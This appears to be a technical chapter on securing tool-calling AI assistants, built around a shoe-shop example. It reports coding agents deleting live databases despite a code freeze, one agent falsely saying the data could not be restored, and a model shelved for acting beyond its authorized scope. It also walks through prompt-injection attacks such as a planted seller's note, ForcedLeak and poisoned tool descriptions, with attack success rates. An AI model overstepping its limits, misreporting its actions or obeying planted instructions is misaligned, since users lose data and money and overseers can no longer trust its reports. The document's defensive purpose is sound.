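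The study paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harms, making 252 conflicts. The goals ranged from finishing a weekly report on time to preventing a hundred deaths, and the harms from leaking an internal meeting schedule to cancelling an emergency dispatch. All the results come from one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In short prompts that offered two options, the model leaned further towards harm when it rated the goal more important and further towards refusal when it rated the harm more severe. Those two ratings accounted for more than half of the variation between conflicts.

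The researchers then placed 94 of the conflicts in fuller settings:

| What the model received | How it had to respond | Harmful responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A short fictional scenario with all the facts | A sentence describing its next action | 47.8% |
| The same scenario | One tool call | 73.8% |
| A mailbox with the relevant messages open and the harmful option stated | A series of tool calls | 45.3% |
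| The same open messages, without the harmful option stated | A series of tool calls | 25.4% |
| A mailbox in which it had to find the messages itself | A series of tool calls | 2.8% |

The first two rows differ only in the form of the response, so a developer who asks a model what it would do may underestimate how often it would request the harmful action.

The 2.8% harm rate in the last row is low partly because the model reached neither the harmful action nor a refusal in 84% of those runs. Roughly one in six of the remaining runs ended in harm. A model that was better at searching a mailbox would probably face the choice more often, and the low overall rate doesn't show what it would choose.

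Jaipersaud and Creager also tested whether an early choice determines a later call. They inserted a one-letter answer into the conversation as if the model had written it, then asked for a tool call. The call was harmful about 98% of the time after the harmful answer and about 3% of the time after the refusal, so errors in consecutive steps were strongly dependent.

These rates shouldn't be applied to other assistants because the study used a single model that is no longer recent. The scenarios were also built around a harmful way to preserve the goal, whereas a shop assistant can normally hand a difficult case to a person.

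The closest equivalent in the shop might be an instruction to keep cancellations below a monthly target. When a customer asks to cancel, the assistant could protect the target by falsely telling her that the parcel has already left. The study didn't test anything this ordinary, but such a problem would need a different remedy from a misunderstanding. The customer can correct a misunderstanding by explaining what she meant, but that wouldn't remove the target from the operator's instructions.

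### Two deleted databases and a shelved model

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. According to SaaStr's account, after more than 100 hours of work, the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated the warning eleven times in capital letters. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July in a post that NDTV reproduces, and wrote that it "should never be possible".

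The agent did more than Lemkin had asked and did it to the wrong object. This was possible because the app used one database for both development and live data, which SaaStr says it hadn't realised, and because the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. According to SaaStr, Replit's software had no way to enforce the freeze. The agent could still run a destructive command, however many times Lemkin told it not to.

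The agent then wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that nobody could restore the data, but SaaStr recovered it. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. The common explanation that the agent "panicked" when a query returned nothing comes from the agent's own messages. Because the agent had just been wrong about the rollback, its account of why it acted is weak evidence.

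Qu and colleagues cite a report by Jer Crane of a similar incident in 2026, in which a coding agent in the editor Cursor, running a Claude model, deleted PocketOS's production database without asking for confirmation. The deletion also removed the backups, which were stored in the same place.

OpenAI found related behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, and announced on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved the model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said that the model fell short on staying within its authorized scope and on telling users what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside services when this was unsafe. It had also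 become better at finishing difficult work instead of stopping short, and Jain said the balance between the two was hard to find. The models in SABENCH faced a milder version of this problem when they had to choose between asking and acting.

These were general agents rather than dialog flows. Replit's and Cursor's agents could run commands on a live database, and OpenAI intended GPT-6.1 Astra to do complex tasks with little human help. By contrast, none of the shoe shop's three tools can delete the table of orders.

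## How attackers steer tool calls

An attacker causes a particular tool call on purpose by putting text where the model will read it, whereas a model that misreads "Cancel the shoes" cancels the wrong pair by accident. The shop's software runs the attacker's call the same way it runs a legitimate one.

### Three places to put the text

The attacker may be a user who signs in to the shop and asks for a refund that the rules forbid, or for the details of a stranger's order. This user controls only their own messages, and a well-built tool runs with the permissions of their session. If `issue_refund` checks the shop's rules and `get_order` checks who owns the order, the user gains little by persuading the model. But if the tools skip these checks and run under an account that can open every order, only the model's refusal can stop the attack.

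Researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection when an attacker's text arrives in something that a tool fetches. Besides web pages and emails, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists documents, log entries and database records among the possible sources. For an assistant that browses the web, Anthropic adds advertisements and the scripts that a page loads. The attacker may never have used the assistant, but the resulting tool call runs with the permissions of a user who asked an ordinary question.

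A less obvious way to steer tool calls is through a tool's description. Under the Model Context Protocol, whoever runs a server writes the descriptions that the model reads when it chooses a tool. Suppose a criminal takes over the courier's tracking server and changes the description to list the customer's home address and order history as required for tracking. The model may well fill these in, and the shop's application would send them to the server. The call uses the shop's own access to its data.

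Attackers can also hide malicious functions in an external tool's code. NVIDIA lists such tools among the supply-chain risks for assistants. Even a sensible call to one of them does damage, and nothing in the model's behaviour looks wrong.

| Route | Who controls the text | Whose permissions the call uses | Typical harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden request | The user | The user's, or the application's if the tools don't check | Refunds against the rules, other people's data |
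| Hostile text in a document or tool result | Anyone who can write to what the tool reads | Those of the user who asked the question | Changes the user didn't want, leaked data |
| Misleading tool description | Whoever runs the tool's server | The application's and the user's | Private data sent to the server, wrong choice of tool |

A security test usually covers only some of these routes. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), for example, plants text in emails, files and database results, but it treats the user as trustworthy and leaves out poisoned tool descriptions. A low attack success rate in such a test is no evidence about the other routes.

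### Refusing a forbidden request when tools are available

Chat models usually decline harmful requests, and a developer might expect the same model to decline when it has tools. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested this with eight models whose weights are public. They took harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs such requests with tools that could carry them out, and presented each one under five conditions:

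- no tools, with an instruction to reply in ordinary text
- no tools, but a system prompt that encourages the use of tools
- the harmful tools visible, with an instruction to reply in text
- the same, after removing a conflicting order to make tool calls from the system prompt
- the harmful tools visible, with an instruction to carry out the request

The researchers worded the instruction for each condition in three ways and averaged the results. When the model had tools, a program checked whether it made the harmful call; otherwise, another model judged the reply.

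All eight models refused less often when instructed to act than in plain conversation, with drops ranging from 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The table shows the two largest and two smallest drops. Its middle column gives the results for the condition that kept the conflicting order.

| Model | Refused in conversation | Refused with tools visible, told to reply in text | Refused when told to act |
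| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

The system prompt alone made little difference. Making the tools visible led every model to refuse less often, even when it was told to answer in prose, and accounted for 35% to 88% of the total drop in refusals. Without the conflicting instruction, it still accounted for 23% to 62%. A developer who had tested the models only in conversation would have rated Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B about equally safe.

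Models with tools still mostly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in their internal activations, the numbers that a model computes on its way to an answer. The researchers fitted a simple measure that separates the two kinds of request in conversation, then applied it to requests with tools. It scored between 0.76 and 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But at the same measured level of harm, the models were less likely to refuse when they had tools, which suggests that a failure to recognise harm does not fully explain the drop in refusals.

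Refusals were also easier to overturn with tools than in conversation. The researchers ran an automated search for text that would overturn a refusal, with the same budget in both settings. Within 40 steps, the search overturned 92% of Qwen3 32B's refusals with tools and 8% of its refusals in conversation.

Part of the gap may come from the method, since the wording and scoring differed between conversation and tool use. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could, and a model that reasons first might behave differently. But *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that refusals also fell when models, including commercial ones, used tools to examine images. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer restored some of the refusals, which suggests that models give the request less weight after a long series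 of tool results.

Recent commercial models don't refuse every malicious request either. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious requests in coding tests and about 82.6% when it operated a computer. It responded harmlessly to 99.71% of harmful requests in conversation tests. Those tests used different requests, so the figures don't isolate the effect of tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that this larger model refused malicious requests least often of the models compared and helped most often with legitimate security work.

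These tests involve malware and surveillance, and a customer's request for an undeserved refund sounds far more innocent. The shop should therefore assume that customers will sometimes persuade the model, and it should enforce the refund rules in the tool.

### The seller's note

Suppose the shop lets outside sellers list shoes and add notes to orders, such as "Box slightly dented". `get_order` returns the note with the rest of the record. The customer bought the black pair from one seller and the brown pair from his competitor. In his note, the first seller asks the assistant to cancel the competitor's order.

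1. The customer asks when the black pair will arrive.
2. The model requests `get_order` for order 1041, and the application runs it.
3. The application puts the result, with the note, into the model's next prompt.
4. The model follows the note and requests `cancel_order` for order 1057.
5. The shop's code adds the signed-in customer's ID. The database finds that order 1057 is hers and is still packed, and cancels it.

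The seller had no right to cancel that order and no tool to do it with, but the assistant had both because it was working for the customer. Security specialists call a program in this position a confused deputy, a term older than language models. A confused deputy holds authority on one person's behalf, and someone who lacks that authority tricks it into acting for them.

The software correctly confirmed that the customer may cancel order 1057, that the order hasn't shipped, and that the call is well formed. It never established that the request came from her. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, trace the problem to the fact that models work on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data. Even the labels that separate the customer's question from the seller's note are more text for the model to interpret.

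The harm the note can do depends on the tools and the session. The shop's assistant can cancel and refund this customer's orders, but it can't open other customers' orders. If it also had a tool for sending email, a note could lead it to send the customer's address to a stranger. An assistant for the shop's employees would be a far better target because it would have access to every customer's record.

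### ForcedLeak

In September 2025 the company Noma Security described such an attack, which it called ForcedLeak, on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building assistants. Many companies have a public web form for sales enquiries, and Salesforce stores what people enter there as a customer record. Noma's researchers put instructions in one of the form's fields. When an employee later asked the assistant about the enquiry, it followed the planted instructions along with the employee's and sent customer data to a web address that the researchers controlled.

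Salesforce restricted where the platform could send data, but its list of trusted addresses still included an expired domain that Noma had bought. Salesforce recovered the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for Agentforce.

The stranger who filled in the form had no access to the company's records, but the assistant used the employee's access on his behalf. A list of trusted addresses helps by limiting what data an attacker can take out, but a model may still follow instructions in a record. Such a list wouldn't help in the shoe shop, where the seller wants a cancellation rather than a copy of the data.

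### Tool results that skip the input rails

According to NVIDIA's tools guide for version 0.20 of NeMo Guardrails, tool messages skip input rails, and the toolkit trusts tool results by default. A developer therefore can't rely on input rails to catch the seller's note.

The guide demonstrates this with a tool that looks up a client's ID. The tool returns a violent phrase where the ID should be. A user asks for a share price on behalf of this client, and the model has instructions to mention the client's ID in every answer. NVIDIA compares three configurations:

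| Rails | Typical result |
| --- | --- |
| None | The answer contains the violent phrase |
| Input rails only | The answer contains the violent phrase |
| Input and output rails | "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." |

The input rail made no difference because the user's question was harmless. The output rail caught the phrase, and the guide describes this configuration as "complete protection". That description is fair for the text on the screen but would be dangerous for a tool that changes something. In NVIDIA's sample code, the application runs every tool the model requested and calls the model again with the results before the output rail checks the final answer.

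If one of those tools were `issue_refund`, it would send the money before the output rail checked the answer. The rail could replace the answer, but that wouldn't reverse the payment. The customer would see an apology and might never learn about the refund.

The output rail may also miss a harmful tool call because the assistant's reply can look harmless. After cancelling the brown pair, the shop's assistant could reply, "Your black shoes should arrive on Thursday." NVIDIA's sample rail checks for offensive, abusive or harmful content, and this sentence contains none. To stop the cancellation, a check has to examine the tool result before the model reads it or the tool call before the application runs it.

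### AgentDojo in 2024

*AgentDojo* gave researchers a common way to measure injection. It simulates an office with email and calendars, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 tasks for an honest user and 27 goals for an attacker, such as sending the user's money to the attacker's account. They combined the tasks and goals within each setting to make 629 test cases. In each case, a tool that the assistant needs for the user's task returns planted text. A program, rather than a model, then checks whether the attack worked by inspecting the state of the simulated bank or inbox.

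The most effective version of a standard attack got GPT-4o to carry out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases. The rate reached 92% in the Slack setting, where attackers controlled much of the text the tools returned. It was zero for a goal that required both booking an expensive hotel and emailing the user's personal data, because the model often did only one of the two.

More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because a weak model that starts following the attacker's instructions may still fail to carry them out. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a general lack of ability, so the benchmark also reports how many legitimate tasks an assistant completes.

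These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the benchmark. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on it. Newer benchmarks are designed to be less predictable. *StepGuard* (2026) describes one called AgentDyn, which includes shopping. Some of the third-party instructions in AgentDyn are helpful, so an assistant can't do well by ignoring them all.

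### Attack rates in 2026

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's system card, the document a company publishes about a model's tests. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

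Newer models do much better. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a benchmark of 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked against several models. The security company Gray Swan built the benchmark with Anthropic, other developers and government institutes in Britain and the United States. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaked data or an unwanted payment.

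| Model | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 15 succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Anthropic, which made the winning model, ran the comparison. It tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so any difference in safeguards should have favoured the competitors. The attacks were fixed in advance, but an attacker who can see whether each attempt works can adjust the next one.

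Anthropic therefore also reports tests with adaptive attackers, who refine their attacks. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning:

| Setting | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | The same with safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code | Software trained on these scenarios against earlier models | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
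| Operating a screen | Software tuned directly on the test cases | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | Professional testers | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

For coding and for controlling a computer through its screen, the safeguards were probes that inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. For browsing, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

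The percentages of attempts hide how unevenly the successes fell. If each attempt on a scenario has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.54% and k = 200, this is about 66%, so one would expect the attacker to break about nine of the 14 screen scenarios, but the attacker broke only one. All of the successes, about 15 in 2,800 attempts, came from that scenario. An average rate is therefore a poor guide for a particular business. The shop's workflow could resemble that scenario or the other 13, and the only way to find out is to test it with attacks.

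The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts the zero for browsing with OpenAI's admission in December that developers may never fully solve the problem. The zero is for the model with its safeguards, as the neighbouring column shows. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible ones, this attacker might still be able to break up to 2.3% of all possible scenarios, at the usual 95% confidence level.

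Attack success rates of 0% have not always lasted, either. Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0% in the coding test that VentureBeat reported in February, but 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, a later model, in July's coding test. The tests may have differed, so the later model isn't necessarily more vulnerable, but a stronger attacker or a new set of scenarios can evidently raise the rate above zero.

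More capable models aren't reliably better at resisting injection, either. *AgentSys* (2026) argues that models become more susceptible as they get better at following instructions, as the AgentDojo results also suggested. In Anthropic's browsing test without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5. That fits the argument, but Opus 5 was more capable than Opus 4.8 and much harder to attack. Training against injection seems to matter more than general ability.

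Opus 5.5, released in September, did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test that Anthropic reports. According to Help Net Security, Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. A shop that chooses a cheap model for simple questions may therefore get one that is easier to manipulate.

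Anthropic says its tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the exact scenario. A real seller doesn't know how the shop's assistant works, and repeated attempts may give him away. But he can also put the same note in thousands of orders, so the attack has another chance to work each time a customer asks about one of them. The tests don't measure this advantage.

### Choosing the tools before reading the data

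All these rates measure how often a model resists text it reads. Another kind of defence is to structure the program so that the text can't determine which tool is called, however the model interprets it.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple way to limit an assistant's tools in 2024. Before the assistant read any data, the model selected the tools that the user's request required, and the application made the others unavailable. If a user asks for a summary of her emails, for example, the assistant can read email but not send it, so it can't follow instructions planted in an email to message an attacker. This cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%.

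It worked so well because many of the users' tasks only required reading data, while the attacks required changing it. In 17% of the test cases, though, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. If the customer asks to cancel the black pair, `cancel_order` has to be available, and the seller's note can get the model to use it on the brown pair. The researchers also point out that planted text could stay in a long conversation until the user asks for something that makes the tool needed for the attack available.

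A fixed plan is stricter, since it settles the order of the calls and the source of their arguments as well as the set of tools. Suppose the customer has selected order 1041 and writes, "Cancel it unless it has shipped, and if it has, give me the tracking number." From her message alone, a model could write this plan:

```python
order = get_order("1041")
if order.status == "packed":
    cancel_order("1041")
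else:
    reply(order.tracking_number)
```

An ordinary interpreter runs the plan. The model that wrote it never reads the order record, so the seller's note can't add a line to the plan or change 1041 to 1057.

A dialog flow already has this property when ordinary code follows it. In the shop's Colang flow, a note in an order record can't insert a cancellation, because a developer fixed the steps before the seller wrote the note. The note can still influence the model if it is in the prompt when the model fills in a value or generates a missing step. In passthrough mode, the flow offers no such protection because the model chooses every tool.

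### Tracking where each value came from

A plan still has to use outside data, and some of that data ends up in the arguments of tool calls. CaMeL, a 2025 design, therefore records the origin of every value. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary software around the model then checks each tool call against rules about the data's origin and the context. CaMeL doesn't alter the model or need access to its internals, so it works with a model that someone else hosts.

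In the shop, the interpreter could label "1041" as the customer's selection, "packed" as the shop's data and the note as the seller's text. A rule for `cancel_order` might accept an order number only if it came from the customer. If a plan passed 1057, a number taken from the note, the interpreter would stop the call even though that order belongs to the customer. The labels let the software check whose words a request depends on, which the confused deputy could not do.

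Tracking can prevent leaks in the same way. A conventional sandbox, which limits a program to certain resources, can allow or forbid email as a whole. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that once the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still make the assistant send private data in a plausible message. A rule based on where data came from could let the assistant email the customer her own receipt but block it from sending her address to a recipient whose name came from a web page.

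This defense makes some legitimate tasks fail. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL therefore lost about one in twelve of the tasks that an assistant could otherwise do. That loss seems acceptable for a bank, but a shop whose assistant mostly answers questions about delivery might prefer to keep those tasks and give the assistant less power.

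Some of the drawbacks are hard to avoid. If a customer asks the assistant to follow the instructions in the seller's message, such as choosing a new delivery date, nobody can write the complete plan before reading the message. AgentDyn's helpful third-party instructions create the same problem.

Later designs try to let the model complete more of its tasks. *CausalArmor* (2026) describes DRIFT, which draws up a plan and constraints from the user's request, enforces them at every turn, and removes suspected instructions from the tools' output. CausalArmor itself tries to clean the output only when doing so is worthwhile. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft's FIDES also tracks the flow of information and aims to block indirect injection with fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. *SPILLWAY* (2026) cites several more designs, including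 RTBAS, IPIGuard and APPA.

The guarantee also depends on the software that enforces it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises the choice of Python because its flexible types and error handling make it hard to analyse a plan before running it and to guarantee where information can flow. The guarantee depends, too, on the rules someone has to write for each tool. A rule that accepts order numbers from any order record, including the seller's note, would let the attack through even if the tracking worked correctly.

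A fixed plan protects against text that arrives after planning, but not against misleading tool descriptions, because the model needs those to write the plan. If the description from the courier's server falsely lists a home address as required for tracking, the model may plan to send one. Rules on data flow could still block the address from being sent, provided the shop wrote them without relying on the description.

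### False data inside a permitted plan

Even if a system perfectly separates instructions from data, an attacker can still influence its output through the data. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a hotel recommendation, where one listing contains text that makes the model always prefer it. The assistant calls the right tools in the right order but recommends the attacker's hotel.

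In the shop, the customer might write, "If the seller expects the black pair after Friday, cancel it." A sound plan would read the seller's note, extract the date, compare it with Friday and cancel if the date is later. Suppose the seller has run out of black shoes and wants the customer to cancel, because the shop penalises sellers who cancel orders themselves. If he writes "Monday" in the note, the plan runs exactly as the customer intended and cancels the order, as the seller wanted.

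His note contains no instruction, so a detector for planted instructions would not flag it. Origin tracking does record that the cancellation depends on the seller's word, and the shop could ask the customer to confirm in such cases. But the record shows only who supplied the date, and the seller is supposed to supply it. To check the date, the shop needs another source, such as its own stock figures or the courier's schedule.

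## Checking a tool call before it runs

Whether a harmful tool call comes from a mistake or from a seller's note, the application can still stop it. Before running a call, it can ask five questions:

1. Is this a tool that the assistant may use?
2. Do the arguments fit the tool's schema?
3. Do the flow's preconditions hold, such as a cancellation before a refund?
4. May this user do this to this object?
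5. Does the call fit what the user asked for?

Checking a tool call's name and arguments requires only the tool definitions. Preconditions depend on the application's state, and authorization depends on the signed-in session and the order record. Judging whether the call fits the request requires interpreting what the customer meant.

### One refund and five checks

Suppose the customer has cancelled order 1041 and the shop owes her $80. The model swaps two digits and requests a refund on order 1401, which belongs to somebody else:

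```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": "{\"order_id\": \"1401\"}"
}
```

| Check | What the software compares | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allowed tool | `issue_refund` with the shop's list of tools | Passes |
| Schema | "1401" with a rule that requires text | Passes |
| Preconditions | The variable `$refund_due`, which must be true | Passes |
| Authorization | The owner of order 1401 with the signed-in customer | Stops the call |
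| Fit with the request | The call with what the customer wrote | Not reached |

The precondition held because `$refund_due` recorded only that the shop owed a refund, not which order it was for. A stricter precondition that also compared the order numbers would have stopped this call. But some tools, such as `get_order`, have no earlier step to compare with. Anyone can call `get_order` at the start of a conversation, so only the ownership check protects another customer's record.

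The last check would also have caught the swapped digits, since the customer asked about order 1041. But if she had typed 1401 herself, the call would have matched her request and passed that check. If she asks to cancel the brown pair and the model cancels the black one, the call passes the first four checks because both orders are hers. The shop therefore needs both authorization and some comparison with the request.

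### IORails: names and arguments

A general-purpose toolkit can check names and schemas without knowing anything about shoes. NVIDIA provides ready-made rails for this in its experimental IORails engine.

One rail, called tool call validation, checks each call before the application receives it. It blocks the request if a call names a tool that the application hasn't declared, if the tool's schema is invalid, if the arguments break the schema, or if a tool that takes no arguments receives some. For a tool that the provider runs on its own servers, such as web search, the rail checks only the type of tool.

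The other rail, tool result validation, runs when the application sends results back. Besides matching the identifiers, it checks that each result names the same tool as the call and has content in an accepted format.

Both rails are ordinary code and make no extra model calls. They fail closed, meaning they block the request if something goes wrong during the check, such as a parsing error. When the model's response arrives in pieces, IORails holds back the tool calls until it has assembled and checked them.

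The refund on order 1401 would pass, since the shop declared `issue_refund` and the argument is text. But an application can declare its tools again with each request, so the shop could generate a schema that accepts only this customer's order numbers, 1041 and 1057. The rail would then reject 1401. The refund tool should still check that the customer owns the order, because application code can turn the rail off for a single request.

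Tool result validation has larger gaps. It doesn't check the content of a result, so the seller's note passes if it is correctly formatted text. It also doesn't compare the result with a schema, and matching identifiers don't prove where a result came from.

The easiest mistake to make is in the configuration, which looks like this:

```yaml
rails:
  tool_output:
    flows:
      - tool call validation
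  tool_input:
    flows:
      - tool result validation
```

The sections are named from the model's point of view, so a tool call is output and a tool result is input. If a developer swaps the two flows or misspells one, IORails can't use the configuration. The toolkit then normally switches to its default engine, which runs neither of these rails. Although the rails themselves fail closed, the assistant can appear to work normally without them, and the only sign of the switch is a warning in the log.

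With `require_iorails=True`, the mistake causes an error when the application starts. The developer can also send a tool result with an invented identifier and confirm that the engine rejects it.

### Tool rails and dialog flows

The built-in IORails tool rails don't work with dialog flows. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, IORails doesn't run the Colang dialog runtime, and a configuration with dialog rails falls back to the default engine, LLMRails. If the shop added its cancellation flow to the configuration above, the flow would run without the two built-in tool rails.

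The default engine also has execution rails, which apply to the actions that the runtime executes. Since version 0.17.0, according to NVIDIA's release notes, developers have been able to write their own tool rails for calls that the model requests. In the toolkit's source code, NVIDIA describes rails that run before a tool and can validate its name, its parameters and the context.

| | Execution rails | Custom tool rails | IORails tool rails |
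| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engine | Default | Default | IORails |
| What they check | Actions that the runtime executes | Tool calls and results | Tool calls and results |
| Who writes the check | The developer | The developer | NVIDIA |
| Engine also runs dialog flows | Yes | Yes | No |

*Engine Feature Support* lists tool-call validation as available on both engines, but only IORails includes a ready-made check. On the default engine, developers can add their own rail, which takes more work but can do more. For example, the shop could write a rail that looks up the owner of order 1401, which the IORails rail can't do.

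Both engines offer a `check` function that tests messages without generating a reply. It runs only input and output rails, so a configuration can pass every such test even if its tool rails are missing.

### Maestro: conditions on the conversation's state

Rasa's Maestro framework concentrates on preconditions. Rasa's *Tool Constraints* explains how a developer attaches a condition to a tool with the keyword `requires`. The shop's might look like this:

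```yaml
tool_constraints:
  - issue_refund:
      requires: session.cancel_order.refund_number
```

The condition refers to `refund_number`, a stored value that belongs to the skill `cancel_order`. The condition is true once that value exists, which should be after a successful cancellation.

Maestro tests the condition twice. It first does so when assembling the tools for the model's prompt, and it leaves out the tool's definition if the condition doesn't hold. It tests the condition again just before the function runs, which matters because a model can still write the name of a tool it wasn't offered, and because stored values can change between the two tests. Maestro applies the same condition when an ordered block starts the tool, so a developer who moves a step into a procedure can't bypass the condition by accident.

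If the framework can't evaluate a condition, it hides and blocks the tool. A misspelled reference in the refund tool's condition should therefore make the tool disappear, which a developer would probably notice the first time they tried a refund. This is much safer than what happens when a flow name is misspelled in IORails.

According to Rasa, however, an unset value counts as false, not as an error. Suppose the shop allows refunds only on orders that aren't in dispute, and stores the result of the dispute lookup in `disputed`. A condition that tests for "not disputed" can pass before the lookup has run, so the developer has to require an explicit false.

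The conditions also check stored values instead of the arguments in the call. If Maestro has stored a refund number for order 1041, the condition also holds for a refund on order 1401. The shop can avoid this by having `issue_refund` take no order number and use the stored refund record. Rivera's tutorial in *Tool constraints* uses a similar condition to hide a flight-status tool until the conversation has produced a booking reference. This prevents the model from calling the tool too early, but doesn't establish whose booking it is.

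### RV4Chatbot's monitor

Some preconditions concern the whole conversation rather than one stored value. In 2024, Gatti and colleagues checked these in RV4Chatbot with a monitor, a separate program that receives each recognised intent and each action and compares the sequence of events with rules in a formal language. In their simulated factory floor, one rule forbids placing an object in an occupied position, and another requires that "left of Robot3" refer to a robot that exists. If an event breaks a rule, the assistant explains the problem and waits for another message.

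The general design and its Dialogflow version check each action before it runs, but the version for Rasa's older framework detects a wrong action only after it has run. Gatti and colleagues accepted this because the change needed only one 150-line file and three lines of configuration. That is reasonable for a simulated factory, where the user can remove a misplaced robot, but a wrong refund would be paid out before the check detected it.

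They report that the monitor always worked as expected, but give no rates for missed violations or false alarms. They measured speed on a conversation of 12 messages and found a negligible delay. The rule on occupied positions doesn't mention removals, so it would apparently keep rejecting a position after the user had cleared it. The test conversation never reuses a position, so it wouldn't have revealed this problem.

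### Authorization at the resource

The ready-made checks in IORails and Maestro don't look up who owns order 1401. NVIDIA's *Security Guidelines for LLM Integrations* puts this lookup in an internal interface, a small program between the assistant and one outside resource, such as the payment service.

The guidelines treat everything the model writes as untrusted, as if the model were "a web browser under the complete control of the user". A web shop wouldn't refund an order just because a browser sent the order number, and it shouldn't for a model either. NVIDIA suggests that developers ask whether they would deliberately put the same interface on the open internet.

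The shop's interface for refunds could be quite short:

```python
async def issue_refund(order_id: str, session):
    refund = await shop.find_refund_due(order_id, session.customer_id)
    if refund is None:
        return {"error": "No refund made. No refund is due on "
                         "an order with that number in this account."}
    return await payments.pay(refund.amount, key=refund.number)
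```

The model still supplies only the order number, and the other values come from the session and the refund record. The lookup succeeds only if the order is hers and a refund is due, so it checks both authorization and the precondition. For order 1401, the lookup finds nothing, so the function never contacts the payment service.

Several of NVIDIA's other recommendations also apply here:

- Each call should run with the customer's own permissions. If the shop's database enforces them too, it can still refuse when a programmer forgets the ownership condition.
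- Only the interface should hold the credentials for the payment service. The model can't reveal a password that never enters its prompt.
- The interface should deny requests by default and permit only the operations on a list.
- The assistant should avoid lasting changes where there is another way. It could, for example, give the customer a link to a filled-in form that she submits herself.

NVIDIA also recommends that the software conceal authorization failures by rebuilding the model's output as though it had never attempted the call. This makes it harder for users to probe for hidden tools, but it is risky because models often invent a result when they get no indication that a tool failed, as the experiments on fabrication showed. The error message in the shop's function is a compromise. The model can see from it that no refund was made, but the wording is the same whether order 1401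 belongs to someone else, has no refund due or doesn't exist.

The comparison with a browser fits a dishonest customer better than it fits the seller's note. When the note gets the model to cancel order 1057, the interface allows the call because the order is hers.

### Progent: rules made from the request

To stop the seller's cancellation, the software has to compare the call with what the customer wanted. CaMeL does this by tracking where each value came from. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a model to turn the customer's request into rules about tools and their arguments.

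Suppose the customer writes, "Cancel order 1041 if it hasn't shipped." Before the assistant reads any outside data, a model receives her message and the list of tools, and writes a policy. In simplified notation, it could be:

```
allow get_order    when order_id == "1041"
allow cancel_order when order_id == "1041"
```

Ordinary code then checks every call the assistant makes. It finds the rules for that tool, applies any that forbid the call, and then looks for one that allows it. If no rule matches, it blocks the call. The seller's note can still lead the assistant to request `cancel_order` for order 1057, but no rule allows that. By default, Progent returns an error that explains the refusal and repeats the user's task, so the assistant can continue with the black pair.

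Unlike the tool selection that Debenedetti and colleagues tried in 2024, Progent's rules limit the arguments as well as the tools.

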